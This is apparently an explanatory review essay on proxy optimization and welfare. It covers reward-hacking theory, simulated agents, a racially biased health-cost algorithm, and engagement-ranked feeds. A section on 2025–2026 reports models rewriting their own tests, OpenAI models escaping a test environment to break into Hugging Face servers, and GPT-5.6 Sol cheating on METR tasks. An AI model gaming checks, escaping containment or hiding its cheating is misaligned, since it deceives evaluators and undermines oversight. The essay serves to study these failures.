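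The other approach is for the principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts, to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the system off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the system sacrifices hours of the principal's sleep for one more second of app use, and the principal's only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

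Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that everything the system takes from the omitted attributes goes into the mentioned ones. If the principal then mentions the attributes with the highest sensitivities, utility is sure to rise as long as the world stays close to where it was at the last check. At (2, 8) the sensitivity of app use is 1/2 and that of sleep is 1/8, so the principal should mention app use. At (5, 5), the best split in this example, the two sensitivities are equal and the guarantee ends. If the user starts at (8, 2), the principal should mention sleep instead. The checks also have to be frequent, because if app use rises from 2 units to 9 before the first one, the user is already worse off.

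Combining the two methods gives a stronger result. If the proxy mentions the most and the least sensitive attributes, the system holds all the others constant, and the principal keeps updating the choice, the process converges to the best feasible state. (The proof also requires that utility be concave and cost convex.)

Neth replies that this assumes the original problem is already solved. To know which attributes are most sensitive, the principal has to be able to measure all of them and know how much each matters, and a principal who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a less demanding version in which the principal notices only whether things are getting better or worse, and stops when they get worse. Even that can be difficult when harm is slow to appear or has several possible causes.

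### Neth's dilemma for decision theory

Neth concludes that the problem extends well beyond AI. Decision theorists advise people to maximize a utility function, but people must first choose which one. A function sensitive to everything that matters is too complicated to write down, and maximizing a narrow one that is easy to write down, such as money, eventually does harm if the balance conditions hold.

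A decision theorist could answer that nobody needs to write anything down because, by the representation theorems of decision theory, anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms already acts as if maximizing some utility function. Under one such axiom, transitivity, a person who prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ also prefers $a$ to $c$. Neth replies that the axioms give very little guidance, because an AI system could obey all of them and still kill everyone. Requiring the system to learn people's preferences as well doesn't help much, since learning them is as hard as constructing a good proxy.

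Neth concludes that consequentialist decision procedures, which tell people to maximize some measure of good outcomes, often defeat themselves in the long run. He applies this conclusion to cost-benefit analysis, to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and to policies that pursue only GDP. The argument seems sound for a system that pushes one fixed measure as high as possible. It is weaker against a ministry that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between two bridges, because the ministry isn't trying to bring the world to the measure's maximum. Neth allows for this, since his results concern the long run and don't cover how soon the harm begins.

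### Measures that leave nothing out

An objective that includes every attribute can still do harm. If the app maximized $9\ln m + \ln s$, its objective would include sleep, but it would still stop at 9 units of use and 1 of sleep. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. These proxies rise with everything people care about but trade the goods off at the wrong rates. Maximizing such a proxy leads to a state where nobody could have more of one good without less of another. However, when the feasible set is bounded, any of these states can be the maximum of some such proxy, including the one that people like least. A restaurant's AI agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could end up sacrificing satisfaction completely.

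Testing the proxy more thoroughly doesn't remove the possibility. In another model by Cross and colleagues, designers check that the proxy is within a small tolerance of true value in all but a tiny fraction of states. Some proxy always passes this check and still has its maximum at the worst state, because it is accurate everywhere except for a thin spike there. Cross and colleagues note that such a proxy isn't very natural, and that they show only that one exists, not how likely training is to produce it.

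Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what it would take to rule out harm altogether. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

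A proxy is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It may still overlook some differences that matter, because it can give two policies the same score when their true rewards differ.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, since cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But the pair becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

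Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. They prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The reason is geometric, as it was for Karwowski and colleagues. If neither reward is constant and the two point in different directions through the space of policies, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

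Limiting the system to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because the policies can still change slightly in every direction. But Skalse and colleagues prove that with a finite list of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this theorem by adding that the policies must not all lie on one line in that space. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that isn't constant ranks them either correctly or in reverse.

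Designers may not find a safe proxy even when one exists. Suppose the robot's proxy counts every room as 1. The proxy is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, because the robot could then score higher by cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, instead of the kitchen. The designers would have to know the true values fairly well to tell whether the proxy was safe. Chatbots and recommenders also choose their outputs with probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so their policies don't form a finite list.

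The theorem does not show that a system with a hackable proxy will hack it. The two policies that the proxy ranks wrongly may never come up in training, and some wrong rankings are harmless. For example, a dishwashing robot would score badly on dishes if it solved climate change instead. That is enough to make its reward hackable, but it is no cause for concern. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict.

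Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward, and counts one as hackable only if maximizing it yields less true reward than a reference policy. If the reference is the user's original habits, an app that can't push her below 3 units of sleep passes this test, but it fails Skalse and colleagues' test because it moves her past the best split. The looser definition seems better for judging whether people end up worse off than before.

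### Complements, growth and weak optimization

The draining argument depends on the assumption that taking away an omitted good frees resources for the measured one. The argument fails if the measured good depends strongly enough on the omitted one. Suppose a tutoring app counts correct answers, and tired students make mistakes, so the score is study time multiplied by sleep, $m \times s$. The app then does best at (5, 5), which is also best for the student. If sleep matters less relative to study time, the app takes away more of it. With a score of $m^4 s$, the app stops at (8, 2), where the student is no better off than at the start, and with $m^9 s$, it stops at (9, 1). An entertainment app's score may hardly depend on sleep over one evening but depend on it much more over a year, if exhausted users eventually quit.

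Goods can also be complements in the user's life but not in the score, and then their complementarity does not protect her. If she enjoys the app only when rested, so that her wellbeing is the smaller of $m$ and $s$, her wellbeing rises from 2 to 5 as $m$ increases, then falls to 1 at (9, 1). The app's objective is still $m$, so it keeps increasing $m$ even as her wellbeing falls. If app use and sleep were perfect substitutes, with wellbeing equal to $m + s$, every split would be equally good for her.

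Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the available resources fixed. Growth in resources can make up for the drain, but inefficiently. If the user can't sleep less than 1 unit and the app takes everything else, her total time would have to grow from 10 units to 17 before she was as well off as at the start. Splitting 17 units evenly would give her a wellbeing of 4.28 instead of 2.77. With some other utility functions, no amount of growth is enough. If her wellbeing is $-1/m - 1/s$, she starts at −0.625, and with 1 unit of sleep she stays below −1 however much app time she has. Growth is also little help when the scarce resource is time, because a day always has 24 hours.

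Weak optimization can be safe because the theorems describe the end of the process, which an app that stops at 5 units never reaches. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. A sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a little information allows some proxy to improve on the status quo. The designers would still have to find that proxy and the right limit on capabilities.

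Whether a small push helps also depends on where a person starts. Moving the original user from 2 units of app use to 3 raises her wellbeing by 0.27. The same one-unit push lowers wellbeing by 0.13 for someone who already uses the app for 6 units and sleeps for 4. In a trial with one user of each kind, the average gain would be 0.07.

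## What has happened when systems were trained on a substitute measure?

The app that competes with sleep is an invented example, but researchers have trained real agents on substitute measures. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play it, with the game's score as its reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

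In CoastRunners, the boat earned more points each time it went in a circle. In DeepMind's *Specification gaming* article (2020), Krakovna and colleagues class this as a problem with reward shaping, which means giving an agent rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behavior scores best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, that means the agent gains points for getting closer to the finish and loses the same points for moving away, so a boat that went in a circle would gain nothing overall.

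The boat is a clear example of specification gaming, but not of a welfare measure being gamed, since the points never represented anyone's wellbeing and the circling made nobody worse off. OpenAI also knew exactly what it wanted, a quick finish, and anyone watching could see that the boat had failed. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk that opens with the same boat, remarks that people more or less know reward hacking when they see it. Wellbeing is much harder to recognize by sight. For example, someone who watches a woman scroll through videos for an hour can't see whether the hour did her any good.

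### Average speed in place of travel time

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used proxies that look more like real measures of public benefit. They built nine across four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and then scored the agents' behavior with a "true reward" they also wrote, so they could observe the target directly.

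In the clearest traffic case, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a highway. The agent controls a few of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The target is short commutes with little acceleration. The proxy replaces commuting time with average speed, which seems equivalent because faster traffic gets people home sooner.

When a car merges, the drivers behind it slow down a little. Agents with small neural networks merged anyway. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The cars on the highway no longer had to brake, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, average speed went up. Average commuting time also went up, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

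Some invented numbers show how both averages can rise. Suppose that 18 cars are on the highway, 2 are on the ramp, and everyone has 10 kilometers to go:

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars wait an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the highway cars | 60 km/h | 75 km/h |
| Speed of the ramp cars | 60 km/h | 0 km/h during the wait |
| Average speed during that time (proxy) | 60 km/h | 67.5 km/h |
| Average journey (target) | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |

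If the wait lasted two hours, the average speed during it would still be 67.5 km/h, but the average journey would take 20 minutes. A car's speed can't fall below zero, so a stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, but its journey time has no upper limit. Any welfare measure that limits how low one person's score can go has the same weakness, because a system can raise the overall score by giving many people small gains while imposing an enormous loss on a few.

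Two other traffic proxies failed. One measured speed only near the merge, much as a city might monitor its highways and push congestion onto local streets. The other penalized lane changes too lightly. A proxy that penalized acceleration too lightly did no harm.

### The pandemic and the insulin pump

The pandemic simulator models an infection in a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections. It then raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions. The proxy combines public health with the economy, and the target also includes political cost.

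Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions sooner. They did well on health and the economy because this kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse on the target because people lived under strict rules while hospitals still looked quiet, which Pan and colleagues assume is politically damaging. Whether the simulated public was worse off is debatable and depends entirely on how much weight political damage deserves. Someone who cares mainly about health and income could reasonably prefer the larger agents.

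In the insulin simulator, the agent doses a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes, using the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. Pan and colleagues use a medical measure of the risk that the patient's blood sugar will fall dangerously low as the proxy. The target is the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, as it matters to a patient who struggles to afford care.

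Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more. But treatment cost, the target here, includes only the price of a medical emergency, not the danger or the fear. If the target had been the patient's wellbeing, the larger networks may have served her better, and the proxy would have looked like the better measure.

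### What changed as the agents became more capable

Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. The true reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies: three of the four traffic proxies, the pandemic proxy that left out political cost, and the insulin proxy. The fall was abrupt in all but the insulin case. At a certain size, the agents switched to a different strategy, such as blocking the ramp, and the proxy jumped while the true reward dropped. A developer who tested only smaller networks and extended the trend would have had almost no warning of the drop.

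Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. When the traffic agent could set its acceleration more finely, its proxy score stayed about the same and its true reward fell. More infection testing in the pandemic simulator had a similar but smaller effect. In one Riverraid experiment, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues' summary counts both Riverraid proxies as harmless, which seems to hold for larger networks but not for longer training.

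Some proxies worked well, including one in Riverraid that rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks trained on this proxy flew better, survived longer and earned more points in the ordinary game by passing checkpoints, although a few agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start. Pan and colleagues designed all nine proxies themselves, so we cannot use the five failures to estimate how often real measures fail.

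Agents gamed proxies even when those proxies correlated highly with the true reward. This happened in three of the four environments where the correlation was tested, although the correlation was lower after training than near the start. In the fourth, where the proxy was average speed, the correlation was negative, so a correlation check would have caught that proxy.

Pan and colleagues tried to flag bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. Each of the three detectors they reported did well on some tasks but scored near chance or below on at least one.

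### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The American algorithm that Hendrycks discusses used cost as a substitute for health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in 2019, is the study behind that example. They had the algorithm's predictions, inputs and objective, which outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product. The figure of 200 million people refers to all tools of this kind, and this one is among the largest.

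Health systems use the algorithm to pick patients for a program that offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. It uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the program automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the program for their patients above the 55th percentile.

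Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients over the years 2013 to 2015. Patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but they were not equally ill:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

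The Black patients at that cutoff had 26.3 percent more chronic illness than White patients with the same score. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia were also worse, so the gap wasn't an artifact of how doctors record diagnoses. For a given number of chronic conditions, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year than a White patient's. Every patient in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons for the difference in cost, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination.

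They then trained new algorithms on the same kind of data and changed only the label, the quantity each algorithm learned to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of those above the 97th percentile when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The change made the algorithm somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as those above the cutoff accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, down from 16.5 percent. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*, a retrained version whose label drew on patients' health reduced the bias by 84 percent.

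Doctors had corrected very little of it. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the program, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from picking patients at random among those with the same scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats this as a well-known case of label bias. The algorithm mismeasured health but didn't game the measure, because it only forecast costs and its training didn't reward it for changing patients or their bills. A more powerful algorithm would only have predicted costs more accurately, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that an accurate prediction of cost is necessarily biased about health. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, the harm appeared only when the networks were large enough to learn to block the ramp.

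The remedies differ too. A better label fixed most of the hospital's problem, but it might not stay accurate once people or systems had a reason to raise its value. If a clinic earned money for every patient in the program, it could start recording more chronic conditions.

### Loneliness in a simulator

Unlike these systems, the agents in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, 2026) had a simulated user whose feelings they could affect. The user's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort adds to a variable that represents accumulated harm. The paper compares agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term wellbeing. The engagement agents learned to provide immediate relief without improving the user's underlying state.

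Much of this result was in the simulator before any agent trained on it, because Adorno and colleagues programmed comfort to cause harm when repeated. A made-up version shows how much depends on that assumption. Say that each comforting chat lowers the user's loneliness by 3 points that evening but raises it by $h$ points on every later evening. After $n$ evenings with a chat, the total change in loneliness is

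$$-3n + h\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which returns to zero when $n = 1 + 6/h$. With $h = 0.2$, the user is better off for a month and worse off from the 32nd evening on. With $h = 0.02$, the harm takes about ten months to outweigh the relief. With $h = 0$, it never does. If people come back for comfort, an agent trained on engagement would offer it every evening in all of these cases. The simulation can show that such an agent finds the comforting policy, but the programmer picks $h$.

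There is some support for a pessimistic choice. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites psychological research in which people get used to pleasant changes, so short-term gains in wellbeing don't always last. The simulator goes further and assumes that comfort leaves a person lonelier than before. The paper also cites work suggesting that feeding addictive tendencies may reduce people's rewards over time, which is closer to the simulator's assumption but concerns addiction, not ordinary comfort.

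An older simulation in *Machine Love* (2023) reached a similar result with a different method. Its simulated person wanders around a grid and stops at cells that appear to meet needs such as belonging. Cells vary in how attractive they are and in how well they meet the need. When an evolutionary search redesigned the grid to maximize flourishing, engagement also rose because the person spent less time wandering. When the search maximized engagement, the two rose together for a while. Then the grid filled with attractive cells that hardly met the need for belonging, and flourishing suffered. *Machine Love* calls the results intuitive "given the assumptions", which is fair, since the simulation treats attractiveness and real benefit as separate from the start.

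Simulations with other assumptions have had better results. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated social media users who differ in impulsiveness and tastes. They trained a recommender with one module that maximizes engagement and another that discourages very long sessions. It reduced addiction-like use without losing engagement, compared with a recommender that only maximizes engagement. Engagement and wellbeing can therefore conflict a great deal or hardly at all in a simulation, depending on how programmers design the users. Researchers need evidence from real people, such as audits of social media feeds, to learn which simulated users are realistic.

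### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, reasoning models that developers had set to write software were sometimes changing the code that scored them, or copying stored answers instead of solving the problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey what researchers have found since these methods became common. They sort the hacks by what the model exploits:

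| What the model exploits | Typical behavior |
|---|---|
| Surface features that raters tend to like | Long answers, confident formatting, sycophancy |
| Checks that look only at the final answer | A correct guess with made-up reasoning |
| The judge or reward model | Using its blind spots, hiding errors |
| Tests, logs and tools | Rewriting the tests |

In an extreme case of interference with a test, OpenAI models taking a hacking test in July 2026 escaped from their test environment. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that would help them with the test.

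Wang and colleagues explain all four kinds of hack with their Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many qualities in an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, and training compresses them into one number. Very different answers can then get the same score, for example a valid proof and a convincing fake. If the fake is easier to produce, training will tend to favor it. This holds even for math and coding problems, where a program can check the answer and developers often assume that the check resists hacking. A program that checks only the answer gives a lucky guess the same score as honest reasoning that reaches the same answer.

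The hypothesis is a useful way to organize the cases, but Wang and colleagues go too far when they call reward hacking "inevitable". For four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies, which were also imperfect, the true reward didn't fall as the networks grew. Wang and colleagues also claim that harmless-looking shortcuts can generalize into deception and other serious misbehavior. If this held widely, it would matter a lot for welfare, because a developer could no longer treat a bit of flattery as a separate, minor flaw. But the survey reports only other people's experiments.

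A case from June 2026 shows how much reward hacking can distort a measurement. METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a full day.

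METR counted as cheating any run in which the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task prohibited. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

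| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI doesn't dispute the behavior. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that the company's documentation for the model acknowledges cases of cheating.

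These numbers concern coding ability, not welfare. They also don't show which part of the training caused the cheating, because METR observed it during tests. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats. A welfare score would be harder to correct. METR could check from a run whether the model had solved the task, because the task had rules and an answer, but a company whose chatbot's user ratings rose would have no comparable way to tell which ratings reflect real help.

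METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would worry more about a future model that appeared to cheat much less, because that model might only have become better at hiding the cheating.

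## Does more engagement mean that users are better off?

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, so how closely engagement tracks wellbeing matters to many people. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes.

The companies have good reasons to rank by engagement. Users produce engagement data in every session without answering any questions, whereas surveys yield far less data. Engagement is also harder to fake than an opinion. People can easily say in a survey that they love documentaries, but watching one takes an hour and a half. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) notes that economists often trust what people do over what they say, since survey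 answers may not predict behavior and people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Ranking by engagement also respects users' choices. Someone who chooses to watch videos of tractor restoration is shown more of them.

Engagement often tracks interest. Someone who watches every cooking video to the end and skips the football videos probably prefers cooking. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) want feeds to draw more on what users say they value, but they grant in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* that ranking by behavior reduces information overload.

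The argument is weakest where people go on consuming things that they don't want.

### A user of two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want a refill, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. A host who considers only how many chips are gone will refill the bowl in both cases.

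A simplified example shows how the same mistake can happen in a feed. Suppose each item takes time that would have been worth 1.2 to the user if she had spent it on something else, and that after each item she continues with probability $p$. She then sees $1/(1-p)$ items on average.

| Feed | Value of an item | $p$ | Items seen | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 × (1 − 1.2) = −2 |
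| Science videos | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 × (2 − 1.2) = +1.6 |

A company that compared the two feeds by session length would choose gossip by five to one.

Kleinberg and colleagues' full model gives the user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and defines her welfare by what the reflective side values. The model has four parameters. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to her reflective side, as long as that side still wants more. For each item she consumes, she gives up $W$, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. After each item, her reflective side still wants more with probability $q$, which the researchers call the content's span. With probability $p$, which they call moreishness, the item prompts her impulsive side to move on to the next one before her reflective side can object.

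A session then has two phases. In the first, her reflective side is still interested. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each one gains her $\bar v - W$. In the second phase, she has had enough but keeps going until an item fails to hook her. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. Her expected session length $T$ and net value $S$ are therefore

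$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the net value would be negative, her reflective side foresees this and she doesn't open the app at all.

The company in this model wants its users to be as well off as possible, but it can observe only how long they stay. With $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0$, a user sees 2 items and gains 4. If the company raises the feed's span to $q = 0.75$, she sees 4 items and gains 8. If it instead raises the feed's moreishness to $p = 2/3$, she also sees 4 items, but her gain falls to 2. An experiment that measured session length would show the same doubling in both cases.

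In the next table, moreishness rises further and span is back at 0.5. In the third column, moreish content is no more enjoyable than other content. In the fourth, it is more enjoyable, so an item is worth $3 + 2p$ while she still wants it.

| $p$ | Items per session, if she uses the app | Net value, items worth 3 | Net value, items worth $3+2p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
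| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.7 | She quits | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 11 | She quits | She quits |

If only the content's moreishness changes, the user's sessions are longest at the point where she gains nothing from the app. If moreishness increases slightly beyond that point, she deletes the app, which would baffle a company that had seen her use rise steadily until then. If more moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and net value rise together up to $p = 0.5$ in this example, then move in opposite directions.

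Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best content, it must either be more moreish than the best content, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, like a series of ten instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also show that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the user's net value when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A defender of engagement would have to show that these conditions hold. A company could check by surveying users after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

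In the model, no user can be worse off with the app than without it, because her reflective side would keep her away if she expected that. The −2 in the gossip example could therefore happen only to someone who misjudged how long she would stay. It is also a substantial assumption that the reflective side is right about what is good for the user. A man may disapprove of his evening hour of silly videos even though nothing else relaxes him.

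### What users said about their Twitter feeds

Milli and colleagues tested whether people wanted to see the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each person, while covering the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each of these roughly twenty tweets, shown together in random order.

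Someone who follows many angry pundits will see a lot of anger in either feed. Comparing the algorithmic feed with the chronological one isolates what the algorithm adds to the user's own choice of accounts.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
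| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

If the ratings were normally distributed, an effect of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithmic feed was angrier than a random chronological one about 63 percent of the time. An effect of 0.06 would mean that readers preferred the algorithmic tweet about 52 percent of the time.

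Twitter's algorithm served its users' stated preferences only slightly better than a list sorted by time, which takes no machine learning. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Readers wanted the political tweets that the algorithm chose less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, since a company wants people to return, but it made them happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious.

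The researchers then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them (yes, no or indifferent), and kept the top ten. The new feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that drop came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

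Ranking by stated preferences may therefore create an echo chamber. This could harm democracy more than the reader, who might enjoy it. The effect may also be partly an artifact of the study, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile toward an out-group, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

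The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general. Each rated tweets at a single point in time, and one by one rather than while scrolling through a feed. Companies already use some survey answers in ranking, so the choice between engagement and surveys is less stark in practice than in this study. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers this way can bring more users back. Some of the conflict may therefore be between short-term and long-term engagement.

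Kim and colleagues looked for the same gap among Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. In a survey, 34 of the 38 people who passed their other checks showed a difference between the posts they said they wanted and those they engaged with. The researchers excluded the other four and interviewed 20 of the 34. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, which they blamed on the ranking algorithm. When they built a feed for an imaginary user, they found it more satisfying than one that maximized engagement. This is weak evidence about what they would enjoy using every day, because people may well like a feed better for having made it themselves.

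### Why replies may mislead the algorithm

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds on X (formerly Twitter) with users' values, which are more general than their opinions of single posts. They used a psychological theory that distinguishes 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and preservation of nature. In September and October 2024, 715 active American users reported their values and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model trained on human judgments labeled the values expressed in the posts. Epstein and colleagues then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in X's algorithmic "For You" feed.

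A rank correlation measured how closely a person's values matched those expressed in a set of posts. It equals 1 if the two put all 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.30 for posts from the accounts that people followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts. The algorithm favored posts that expressed tradition, security or obedience to rules over those that expressed caring or concern for nature.

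People's own engagement suggests a reason:

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but some reply in order to argue. Replies were only 6.8 percent of engagement, but X's ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other kind of engagement counted the same as a like, replies would make up up to two thirds of the total weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop in which, for example, a Democrat tells a conservative politician that he is wrong, the algorithm treats her reply as a sign of interest, and she is shown more posts that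 make her angry.

This explanation is plausible, but the study was observational and didn't test the effect of changing the weight on replies. The personal engagement data with value labels covered 961 events from 149 people, and 6.8 percent of 961 is about 65 replies, which is very few to base a partisan difference on. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Epstein as saying he would need more research to explain the difference. Republicans may have seen more posts that suited them if X had more right-wing content overall. In a replication, the result for Democrats was similar, at −0.20, but the result for Republicans became slightly positive.

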